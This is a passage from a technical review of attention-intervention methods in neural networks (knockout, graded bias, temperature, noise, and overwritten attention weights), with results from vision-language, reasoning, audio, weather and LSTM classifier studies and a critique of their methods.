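In models that take images as well as text, a flat curve from cutting only the link between the image and the last position would often mislead, because most of the image's influence could pass through the question tokens. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockout to four models from the LLaVA family, which turn an image into a row of tokens and place it before the question. They cut connections among the image, the question and the last position, using six types of question about photographs with roughly 920 examples of each. In the lower layers, the question tokens took in general information about the whole image. In the middle layers, they took in details of the objects relevant to the question. The combined information passed from the question to the last position only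 in the higher layers.

A more recent study, *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used the method on a conflict. The prompt contained an image and a text that supported different answers, together with an instruction saying which of the two to follow. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and the window was three layers. A plain loss of probability would be a poor measure here, since an edit can lower both answers or merely change the wording. The study therefore kept only the probabilities of the two competing answers, allowing up to ten wordings of each, and rescaled them to sum to 1. It then computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the cut, and gave it a minus sign if the instructed answer had lost ground. With one wording per answer, a shift from 0.8 against 0.2 to 0.4 against 0.6 would score

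$$-\left(0.8 \ln \tfrac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.6}\right) \approx -0.33$$

Cutting the answer tokens off from the image or text the model was told to use made only a marginal difference. Cutting the instruction tokens off from that image or text shifted the balance strongly towards the wrong answer. In the deeper layers, cutting the answer off from the instruction made the model follow the instruction much less often. Information from the image or text had evidently reached the answer through the instruction tokens.

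Instruction tokens are close to the answer, so they might relay information only because of their position. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared the words that name the image or text with nearby words about output format, such as a request to answer with a single word. Blocking the evidence from reaching the format words had minimal effect, while blocking it from reaching the words that name the source did substantial damage. They also applied a logit lens to the instruction tokens in the deeper layers, and the favoured answer matched the instructed one in over 95% of cases, all chosen because the model had followed the instruction. This shows that the decision can be read from those tokens, while the knockouts show that the model uses it.

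Knockout can also correct a wrong answer. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, studied vision-language models that answer a question about one image correctly but fail when irrelevant images accompany it. Adding five of these distractors lowered average accuracy across three models and five benchmarks by 13.3 percentage points. Solid black images of the same size lowered it by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the distractors' content rather than the longer input. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered little of the lost accuracy.

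To find the route, they masked different connections in layers 9 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. They tested each cut on 2,323 questions that the model got wrong because of the distractors and on 4,118 that it still answered correctly.

| Connection cut in layers 9–17 | Spoiled answers repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From distractor images to every other token | 56% | 5% |
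| From distractor images to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| From anything before an image to that image's tokens | 10% | 57% |
| From distractor images to the position that outputs the answer | 3% | 2% |

Blocking text tokens from attending to the distractors helped almost as much as removing the distractors from those layers entirely, and the full removal also repaired 92% of the questions that blocking repaired. Preventing image tokens from attending to earlier input, a remedy proposed in other work, still let the text attend to the distractors and did far more harm. Masking the text's attention to the distractors in all 28 layers repaired 57%, so masking it in only the nine middle layers achieved about four fifths of the possible gain. Masking it in the last ten layers repaired only 5% to 13%, depending on the benchmark.

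Correcting an answer is in one respect stronger evidence than spoiling one, because almost any damage to a network can spoil an answer, but few kinds will correct one. The correction could still have come either from removing the distractors or from stronger attention to the relevant image. The attention figures make the second explanation less likely on average. Question tokens gave about 10% to 15% of their attention to images, and with five distractors the relevant image received between 23% and 39% of that. The distractors therefore received about 6% to 12% of the total, and masking them would raise the other weights by only 6% to 13%. Individual heads could differ considerably from these averages.

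Two models can also use different routes for the same job. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 and OpenVLA, which control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They masked whole pathways in all layers and measured the success rate over 200 attempts per group of tasks. On the longest tasks, π0.5 fell from 93.5% to 0% when its action tokens could not attend to the images. When they could not attend to the text, it fell to 39% on those tasks but changed by at most 1.5 points on three other groups. OpenVLA failed every task without the text, but without the images it still succeeded in 16% to 44% of attempts on those three groups, down from about 75%. Cutting pathways that should not matter had little effect, and a later section discusses this check.

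A drop in success after a knockout can come from misleading information that the cut itself creates, even if the cut connection carried nothing the task strictly required. Shi and colleagues also blocked π0.5's image and text tokens from reading each other while the model built its representation of the prompt. Success on the longest tasks dropped to 0%, but it rose to 71.5% when they additionally stopped the action tokens from reading the text. The first cut had left instruction tokens that had never been combined with the image, and reading them may have misdirected the actions. This explanation is tentative because adding the second cut brought no improvement on the other groups of tasks.

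### Which reasoning steps does a later step need?

In models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, we can similarly ask which sentences depend on which earlier ones. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) proposes a method that masks attention to one sentence, runs the model once over the existing text, and uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted distribution changes at each token of a later sentence. The measurements for every pair of sentences form a map of these dependencies.

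In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared sentence masking with their own method, which does not intervene on attention. It deletes a step from the text, records how the average log probability of each later step changes, and fits a linear model in which each earlier step adds or subtracts a fixed amount. They tested four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on five sets of problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, deletion scored up to 15% to 30% better than sentence masking on faithfulness to the model's behaviour, measured by the area under a perturbation curve. Such curves usually track how the output changes as the parts rated important are removed, and a test of that kind is likely to favour a method that works by removal.

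Both methods keep the remaining sentences as the model first wrote them. Suppose one step works out that a box holds 12 eggs and the next says "12 × 3 = 36". Masking or deleting the first step leaves the 12 readable in the second, so a third step that uses the total may show no dependence on the first. The model might never have written the second step without the first, but testing this would require regenerating the reasoning after the edit. *Thought Anchors* includes a separate method that does this, though it takes much more compute. Sentence masking is best suited to showing whether the model goes back to an earlier sentence while writing a later one.

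### The layers with the most attention can matter least

Knockout measures an effect layer by layer, so a researcher can compare the effect with the amount of attention at each layer. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Progressive Cramming* for a token whose single vector encodes a whole text. They adjusted the vector until a frozen language model, given only that vector, reproduced the text word for word. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold about 1,400 tokens.

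Placing the vector in front of the original text, which the model could still read in full, had the side effect of lowering accuracy on HellaSwag from about 62% to 41%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick which of four endings best continues a passage, so guessing gives 25%. The vector received 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers, and an obvious explanation for the drop was that it drew attention away from the real text.

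Tarasov and colleagues tested this by masking the vector's scores in three ways:

- in one layer at a time
- from the first layer upwards, adding one layer per run
- from the last layer downwards, adding one layer per run

For each run they measured how well the model could still reproduce the compressed text, as well as its accuracy on HellaSwag.

Masking the vector in one of the earliest layers sharply reduced reproduction and left HellaSwag accuracy the same or slightly better. Masking it in a layer where it received the most attention had no appreciable effect on either result. The paper calls these high-attention layers intermediate in one passage and late in another, but they are clearly separate from the early layers where masking reduced reproduction.

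Leakage could still have explained the single-layer result, with the other high-attention layers compensating for the masked one. The cumulative runs are evidence against this. Masking from the bottom up returned accuracy to normal after the first several layers. Masking from the top down left accuracy low through most of the network, and it recovered only when the mask reached the early layers, by which point every high-attention layer was already masked. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the heavy attention is a symptom of the compression and that the early layers cause the loss of ability. They found the same asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

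The other tokens may plausibly absorb the vector's influence early on, so that blocking the vector afterwards is too late. The experiment also shows that masking a heavily attended token can have little effect. Removing a token that holds 20% to 60% of the attention multiplies the remaining weights by 1.25 to 2.5, yet doing so in any one of those layers barely changed the answers.

### Leaving the first and current tokens readable

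Geva and colleagues noticed that blocking the last position from attending to the first tended to lower the answer's probability substantially, whichever word came first. They repeated their main experiment without ever blocking attention to the first position. The losses peaked at the same depths, but the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%. Between layers 5 and 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation fell from about 20% to less than 5%.

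When a prompt begins with the subject, this change also leaves one subject token readable, which could explain part of the difference. It can't explain much of it for longer names, because the earlier tokens of a name contributed so little in the other test. A better explanation is that the first token is an attention sink, and masking a sink greatly amplifies what a head reads from the other tokens.

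In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a variant of knockout to address this problem. They let the last position attend only to itself and the first token by masking everything in between. The code is the same as for ordinary knockout with a long list of sources, but the aim is to stop a layer from fetching information while keeping its output close to what a head produces when it has nothing to fetch. In the six models they studied, the last position already gave between 63.9% and 79.5% of its attention to those two tokens, averaged over layers, heads and prompts.

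Their prompts came in pairs such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They wrote 162 questions in four formats and counted a model as correct if the right answer's logit exceeded that of the paired wrong answer. The models were right on at least 91.8% of the positive prompts but only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated ones. Even so, inserting "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, though often by too little to change which answer had the higher logit.

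The experimenters then applied the restricted reading from a chosen layer through to the last one. This raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models:

| Model | Unedited | With restricted reading in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

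These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best starting layer for each model, chosen on the same prompts. The best layer was always in the upper half of the network. The logit lens, which reads the answer straight from an intermediate vector and so in effect discards the later layers entirely, helped less and reached at most 61.6%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some later attention layers follow a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian" and overriding a negation that earlier layers had processed correctly.

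Restricting attention in a sliding window of layers in Llama-3.1-8B separated the two processes. The restriction sharply lowered accuracy around layer 14, improved it around layer 17, and made little difference much later. A window covering both layers could have shown almost no change because the harmful and helpful effects offset each other. These runs kept the attention patterns at the last position fixed in all other layers, so later layers could not compensate by attending to other tokens.

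The variant stays near normal operation but gives less detail, because it blocks every token in the middle of the prompt together. It can locate the layers that retrieve something important, but finding which word they retrieve it from requires a narrower cut. The averages also hide the heads of greatest interest. The restriction barely affects a head that gives 95% of its attention to the first and current tokens, while a head that normally puts most of its attention on the word "amphibian" has to shift all of that attention to two tokens that usually receive little.

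## What happens when attention is shifted by degrees or disturbed with noise?

A knockout gives two measurements, one with a connection intact and one without it. A graded edit lets a researcher raise or lower the attention to chosen tokens in steps and plot the output against the size of the change, producing what pharmacologists call a dose-response curve.

The curve includes small edits that keep the model close to normal operation, whereas masking a heavily attended token can move it far from normal operation. The curve also helps separate a specific effect from general damage. An edit that only damages the model should lower accuracy whether it raises or lowers attention to a token. If accuracy rises when attention is shifted one way and falls when it is shifted the other way, the amount of attention to that token probably matters for the answer.

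### Changing the weights gradually

The simplest graded edit adds a bias $b$ to the attention scores of a group of tokens. As with a single token, this multiplies the odds of the group's total weight by $e^b$. Multiplying the group's weights by $e^b$ and then renormalising has the same effect.

The effect of a bias $b$ depends on the starting attention weight, so the same bias can change attention a lot in one head and hardly at all in another. Plotting the output against the attention the tokens received is therefore better than plotting it against $b$, because a flat curve against $b$ may only mean that the attention barely changed.

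Changing the softmax temperature doesn't require choosing any tokens. The edit divides every score by a number $T$, so each new weight is proportional to $a_j^{1/T}$. Values of $T$ below 1 concentrate attention on the highest-scoring tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly, but the order of the tokens stays the same. Writing $\beta$ for $1/T$, the effect of a small change on the head output is

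$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \beta} = \sum_j a_j\,(s_j - \bar{s})\,v_j, \qquad \bar{s} = \sum_j a_j s_j$$

This is the covariance between scores and values, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. If tokens with high scores carry no different content from the rest, a small change of temperature leaves the output alone even though the weights change. The earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 0, 2 and −1, comes close to this case:

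| Edit | Weights afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.40 |
| Adding 1 to the score of token 2 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0.87 |
| Doubling the weight of token 2, then renormalising | 0.534, 0.393, 0.072 | 0.71 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.22 |

An attention sink complicates temperature experiments. Suppose the sink has a score of 10 and 1,000 other tokens have a score of 0. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the sink's weight from 0.96 to 0.13 and multiplies the weight on the other tokens by 20. In this head, the edit mostly removes the sink, even if the researcher wanted to flatten the attention among ordinary tokens. Attention temperature is different from the better-known sampling temperature, which divides the final logits and so affects only how the model picks its next token.

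A graded edit can also act on the queries and keys. If a researcher adds a vector $\alpha d_Q$ to the query and $\alpha d_K$ to every key, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, the new score is

$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + \frac{\alpha\, d_Q^{\top} k_j + \alpha\, q_i^{\top} d_K + \alpha^2\, d_Q^{\top} d_K}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The last two terms are the same for every token $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. This leaves a bias proportional to $d_Q^{\top} k_j$, which favours tokens whose keys point in the direction $d_Q$. The model's own keys determine which tokens gain attention, so nobody has to label the tokens. In a model that rotates queries and keys by position, if $d_K is added before the rotation, its contribution depends on the distance between the two tokens and no longer cancels.

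### When more attention helps, and when it becomes too much

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) presented PASTA, a method for steering attention that lets a user mark the part of a prompt the model should emphasise, without changing the trained parameters. Across four tasks, PASTA improved LLaMA-7B's average accuracy by 22% over prompting with a few worked examples. *AtMan* (2023) manipulated attention to explain a transformer's predictions.

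Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller dose-response experiment in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 84.7% with only the relevant document and 27.6% with only the 19 irrelevant ones, where it presumably answered from memory or by guessing.

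The researchers ranked the model's 672 heads by how much attention each gave to the relevant document while the model wrote its answer. Only 37 heads gave it more than 10% on average, most of them in the middle layers. The top head gave the relevant document 29% of its attention when the model answered correctly and 10.6% when the irrelevant documents had led it to a wrong answer. This is only a correlation, so the researchers then changed the attention directly.

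For each query, their edit replaces the total weight $\pi$ on the relevant document with $\pi^\tau$, then rescales the weights inside and outside the document so that they still sum to 1. An exponent $\tau$ below 1 raises the document's share, and one above 1 lowers it. At $\tau = 1{,}000$, the largest value they tried, the share is practically zero, so that end of the curve corresponds to the all-or-nothing cut.

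Editing the top 20 heads raised accuracy to 91.6% at $\tau = 0.1$, and lowering the document's share of attention in these heads reduced it to as little as 32.0%. The effect depended on which heads were edited. At $\tau = 0.3$, editing up to 20 randomly chosen heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3%, and editing 50 reduced it.

Editing heads beyond the top 20 reduced the accuracy gain, and editing 600 heads at $\tau = 0.1$ brought accuracy below the unedited 59%. By the formula, this edit raises a head's attention to the document from 20% to 85%, or from 1% to 63%. Most heads are closer to the second case, since only 113 of the 672 normally gave the document more than 5%. Accuracy may decline because the edit forces these heads to read text they usually ignore, which probably disrupts whatever they normally do for the model.

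The edit that reached 91.6% used a label marking where the answer was, so the result is evidence about how the heads work rather than a practical gain. To do without the label, Zhu and colleagues trained "focus directions", one vector for the queries and one for the keys of each head, to maximise attention to relevant documents in the training questions. On other questions, these directions raised accuracy from 59.4% to at most 67.1%, with $\alpha = 0.3$ in the top 20 heads. The 67.1% is slightly inflated because it is the best of several settings compared on the same test questions. Reversing the directions lowered accuracy below the baseline.

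The focus directions shifted attention mainly from the attention sink to the documents. The relevant document gained the most, while attention to the irrelevant ones stayed the same or rose slightly. It is unclear how much the key vectors contributed. The paper's formula has no rotation and adds the same vector to every key, so the vector cancels as shown above. Llama models do rotate their queries and keys, so the key vectors could have had an effect if they were added before the rotation.

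### Biasing attention towards function words

Increasing attention to a token does not necessarily help, even when the token matters. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* using function words, which they define as articles, ten common prepositions and punctuation marks. They had proposed that these tokens form a chain that relays context along a sentence. If the tokens do this by receiving attention, increasing that attention should help the model use earlier text.

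In one study, researchers added a bias of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 to the attention score of every function word, in all heads of all layers. They tested this on Wikipedia passages and reported the effect at different distances between tokens. At a bias of 2, mean attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Model | Repetitions with different random seeds | Reported effect |
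|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant gain; best +0.33 percentage points |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm at every bias; worst −5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average +1.6 points at 10–30 tokens and −0.3 points at 40–90 tokens |

In OPT-1.3B, the largest gain was 2.82 points, at a distance of 15 tokens, and performance fell by 1.53 points at 40 tokens. Dangal and Shakya put the net effect across distances at about zero. They conclude that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states, the vectors the model computes at those positions, and that the amount of attention these words receive has little causal importance.

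The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Both LLaMA results rest on two runs, and the paper describes the harm in the 3B model as preliminary. That harm was also largest at the smallest bias, 0.1, which raises a token's odds by only about 10%, whereas a bias of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. This odd pattern may be due to chance. The p-values for OPT appear to be uncorrected for the number of distances tested, so some of its mixed pattern may be due to chance too.

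It is also unclear how much attention shifted. The paper checks the shift only at a distance of five tokens, but the absence of an effect matters most at 40 to 90 tokens, where the paper acknowledges that a sink or a saturated softmax could have absorbed the bias. Even at five tokens, the reported rise is surprisingly small. In a single head, a bias of 2 would raise each function word's weight by as little as 16% only if function words already held about 84% of the attention. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, is the same as the average the paper gives elsewhere for all tokens at that distance. The check may therefore have mixed function words with other tokens, in which case the actual increase for function words is unknown.

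The outcome of this test is also unclear, because the paper reports it in percentage points of "degradation", a word it defines earlier as the fall in attention with distance and doesn't redefine here. If the earlier definition still applies, the figures measure attention rather than the quality of the model's predictions.

Even a clean null result would leave open whether attention to function words matters in particular heads. Zhu and colleagues gained more than 30 percentage points by editing 20 heads, but the gain disappeared when they edited 600. Editing every head could likewise help in a few heads but do damage in the rest, which would hide the benefit.

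Two further experiments bear on the paper's conclusion. In the first, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries damaged GPT-2's predictions less than inserting random words did. At 80 tokens, the target word's probability fell by 0.007 with commas and 0.029 with random words. This fits the idea that a comma helps because the model computes something at its position, although the random words were also inserted in different places. In the second experiment, models had to recall one of four facts. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above the three distractors in 84.0% of trials, and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. The paper cites this as evidence against the importance of attention, but attention falls off more slowly with distance in OPT, so an attention-based explanation would predict that OPT does better.

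### When changing attention leaves a wrong answer wrong

*Why Can't They Remember?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger null result, comparing an attention edit with a different repair of the same failures in models that take spoken conversation as input. The first utterance had a background sound such as rain, and the final question asked the model to identify that sound from four options. In conversations of 16 turns, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 56% of the time, compared with 70% when the question immediately followed the sound.

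The researchers took 80 failed cases at each of three conversation lengths and increased the final position's attention to the first utterance in the last layer. Accuracy on these cases, initially 12.5% to 15%, rose by 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points. All the confidence intervals included zero, and boosting a random span of the same kind changed accuracy by −1.3 to +1.2 points. Blocking attention to the user's other utterances raised accuracy by 0 to 2.5 points. They also tried the boost at different depths and with factors of 2, 4 and 8, and the best combination raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

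They then left attention unchanged and replaced the whole hidden state at the final position in layer 25 of 28. When the replacement came from a correctly answered conversation with the same sound, accuracy on failed 16-turn cases rose from 13% to 75%. Accuracy reached only 17% with a state from a conversation with a different sound, and 22% with one from another failed case with the same sound. The hidden states in failed cases still contained some information about the sound, since a simple classifier trained on layer 25 could identify it from ten options in 48% of failed 16-turn cases.

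Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the sound in a form that its last layers can't use and that misdirected attention is unlikely to be the main cause. The two repairs differed greatly in effect, although the intervals for the attention edits are wide enough to allow gains of several points. The attention edit was also much narrower, changing what the final position read late in the network, when other positions might already have failed to pass the sound on. In the vision-language models discussed earlier, image information reached the answer through the question tokens in the middle layers, a route that this edit would miss. The hidden state from a successful conversation may already contain the decision, so inserting it near the top shows that the last layers can turn a good state into an answer but doesn't locate the original fault.

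### Random noise before and inside the softmax

To test with noise, the experimenter changes attention at random and observes how much the output varies across runs. Noise can have very different effects depending on whether it is added to scores, values or outputs, as the sensitivity formulas given earlier show.

Noise added still earlier, to the queries and keys, affects the weights through the scores. Adding a random vector $\varepsilon$ to the query changes the score of token $j$ by $\varepsilon^{\top} k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. Every score depends on the same $\varepsilon$, so any part that the keys have in common cancels in the softmax, and only differences between keys affect the weights. With $d_k = 64$ and key components of variance 1, a typical key has length about 8, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each component of the query gives each score noise of standard deviation about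 $\sigma$.

Analog computer chips add noise to the queries, keys and values together, because they multiply vectors by the trained matrices using physical quantities that fluctuate, such as electric currents. A saturated softmax suppresses small noise on the queries and keys, as it does small noise on the scores, but not noise on the values. If accuracy dropped on such a chip, the projection responsible could be identified by simulating the noise in one projection at a time, but not from the drop alone.

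Another method draws the attention weights themselves at random. A head's weights already form a probability distribution over tokens, and its output is the average value vector under that distribution. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, replace this exact average with a sample. For each query they draw $\nu$ tokens, with repetition, according to the attention weights and average the values of the tokens drawn. The new weights still sum to 1. With the head's inputs fixed, the output is correct on average, and its covariance is

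$$\frac{1}{\nu} \sum_j a_j\,(v_j - z)(v_j - z)^{\top}$$

The noise increases as the number of draws, $\nu$, decreases. In the example with values of 0, 2 and −1, the standard deviation is 0.95 for one draw and 0.32 for nine. If all values are equal, there is no noise, because the result is the same whichever token the head reads. The noise is largest where a head divides its attention among tokens with different values.

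Sampling tokens in proportion to their attention weights can still change attention abruptly. If a head gives 99% of its attention to a sink, nine draws all land on the sink 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, some other token gets a weight of at least one ninth, although all the other tokens together normally share 1%.

Yadav and colleagues use this noise to estimate uncertainty. They first choose $\nu$ so that the random deviations are about as large as the model's errors on held-out data. Then they run the model repeatedly on the same input and treat the spread of its predictions as a forecast range. Their main test used ClimaX, a 108-million-parameter weather model, to forecast conditions three days ahead. The selected $\nu$ lay between 7 and 12, and the sampling affected every forward pass. The average of 19 noisy forecasts had a correlation of 0.957 with the observed departures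 from normal weather, compared with 0.968 for the unedited model. ClimaX evidently doesn't need exact attention weights, at least if errors in them average out.

The ranges were also fairly realistic. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 80%. On a measure of miscalibration where a perfect forecast scores 0, the stochastic version scored 0.047, and five other ways of estimating uncertainty scored between 0.11 and 0.24. Rescaling each of those methods' ranges by a fitted factor lowered their scores to between 0.041 and 0.106, so one of them then did slightly better than the stochastic version. The stochastic version took 3 minutes to prepare on one GPU, while the others took from 14 hours to almost 12 days.

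The overall size of the spread matches the errors because the researchers fitted $\nu$ to them. The spread also varies usefully from one input to another, which is the more informative finding. The best amount of noise depends on the purpose. In one ClimaX run, raising $\nu$ from 9 to 25 worsened miscalibration from 0.040 to 0.093 but improved a combined score for accuracy and spread from 153.6 to 135.4 (lower is better). These are numerical forecasting models, and a language model that must copy an exact name from its prompt might tolerate sampling less well.

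### Noise that bypasses the attention weights

The name of a noise method doesn't always identify where the noise goes. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, wanted more varied Arabic stories for children's reading tests. One of their methods is "attention-logit noise", but its formula adds the noise after the output projection:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V W_O + \varepsilon$$

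The noise goes into the residual stream and doesn't change that layer's attention scores or weights. A saturated softmax can't dampen it, so the results don't measure how sensitive the models are to noise on attention logits.

The distinction matters because a reader who relied on the name might conclude from the results that small errors in attention scores ruin text generation. In samples of 50 stories, the noise made 28% of ALLaM 7B's stories, 34% of Fanar 9B's and 44% of Phi-4-mini's degenerate into repetition or incoherence. Without noise, none of these models' stories did.

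Khalid and colleagues also added noise to the residual stream after each chosen block, which caused no collapse in any of their five models. This is puzzling because noise on the projected attention output enters the residual stream just before the same block's MLP, only half a block earlier. The paper gives a formula for the size of the residual noise, based on the typical size of the model's activations, but doesn't spell out the calculation for the attention noise. A difference in noise strength could explain part of the difference in results.

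When a variant scaled the noise by how concentrated the attention weights were, collapse fell to between 0% and 2%. The researchers attribute this to adding noise only when the model focuses on a few tokens. But the variant also generally adds less noise at the same maximum setting, because its scaling factor, the largest attention weight averaged across heads, is at most 1. Comparing it with constant noise of the same average strength would show whether the timing helped.

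## What happens when the attention pattern is replaced or frozen?

A researcher can bypass the scores altogether and write new attention weights after the softmax. If the new weights are $a_j'$, the head output changes by

$$z' - z = \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,v_j$$

If the new attention weights also sum to 1, any component shared by all the value vectors contributes the same amount to the output as before. Even a drastic change to the weights therefore has little effect if the tokens that gain weight have value vectors similar to those of the tokens that lose it. The effect depends on how much the value vectors differ, which depends on the network's computation before the attention layer.

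### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Several papers in 2019 overwrote attention weights to test whether the weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a hidden state from each word to the next. They were usually bidirectional LSTMs, which read in both directions, so the hidden state at one word can contain information from the whole text. An attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, which served as the value vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the words and presented the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

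Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if an attention heatmap explains a prediction, a very different heatmap should produce a different prediction. They kept the hidden states of each test text fixed, shuffled the attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often small, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

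They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when two distributions don't overlap. For many texts, the difference they found was close to that maximum. In the film review, the new weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the prediction at 0.01.

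The exception was diabetes detection from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention weights usually changed a model's answer if it had detected diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that these positive predictions depend on a few telling words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that alternative attention weights that barely change the prediction are easy to find in a classifier with two classes. The final layer in effect computes one number $u_j$ from each hidden state, and the prediction depends only on the sum $\sum_j a_j u_j$. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so there are 179 weights to adjust. They only have to add up to 1 and keep $\sum_j a_j u_j$ about the same. A confident prediction leaves the weights even more freedom. If an output of 0.01 may move by 0.01, its logit can take any value below about −3.9.

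In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used the model's own ranking of the words or sentences instead of an invented one. Their models sorted documents into five or ten classes, by topic or by star rating. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest, which has the same effect as score masking. Without the rescaling, they reasoned, the document's vector would shrink towards zero, giving the final layer an input unlike any in training.

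In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents. Removing a random sentence had less effect. In 8% to 12% of documents, the decision changed only when the top sentence was removed, and in 1% to 3% it changed only when the random one was.

Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few removals. They compared the result with a ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. In every model with an encoder that mixes information between words, the gradient ranking changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. This may be because the sensitivity of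 the output to a weight is the value vector, as in the formulas given earlier, so the gradient reflects the content that the weight leaves out.

The result depended heavily on the encoder. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes only neighbouring words, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder at all, attention generally ranked the words at least about as well as the gradient did. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern when they correlated attention with gradients. On film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for a network that processes each word separately. A recurrent encoder can apparently spread the evidence over many hidden states, so the final layer could find it in many places besides a highlighted word.

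### Would a model learn the alternative weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected mainly to how Jain and Wallace obtained the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new ones separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether each task needed attention by training models with all attention weights fixed at equal values. On two news-topic tasks, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks because attention weights that a model doesn't need can't be good evidence about whether attention explains its predictions. The largest drop in F1 was on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random starting points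 to see how much the attention weights vary between runs. The weights varied a lot for texts without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those texts less impressive.

Then they trained an adversary, a complete second LSTM with its own attention layer. Its loss on each text was

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}$ stands for the predictions and $\alpha$ for the attention weights of the adversary $a$ and the base model $b$. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the summed difference between the predicted probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Training therefore rewards the same predictions with different weights, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more stress on the difference. On four tasks, adversaries with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the base model had F1 scores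 within 0.01 of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that models with misleadingly different weights do exist, although the search text by text had exaggerated how far the weights can move.

The last test fixed each word's attention weight in advance, used those weights to train a simpler model that processes each word separately, and measured the model's F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film comments | Film reviews |
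|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The base model's attention weights were useful to a network that had not learned them, so they pick out informative words. The adversary's weights did much worse than equal weights on the two film tasks, but better on diabetes and anemia. The diabetes result is hard to interpret because the adversary at this setting of $\lambda$ was itself a weaker classifier, with an F1 score of 0.690. The film reviews give a cleaner comparison because the adversary itself still scored 0.905 there.

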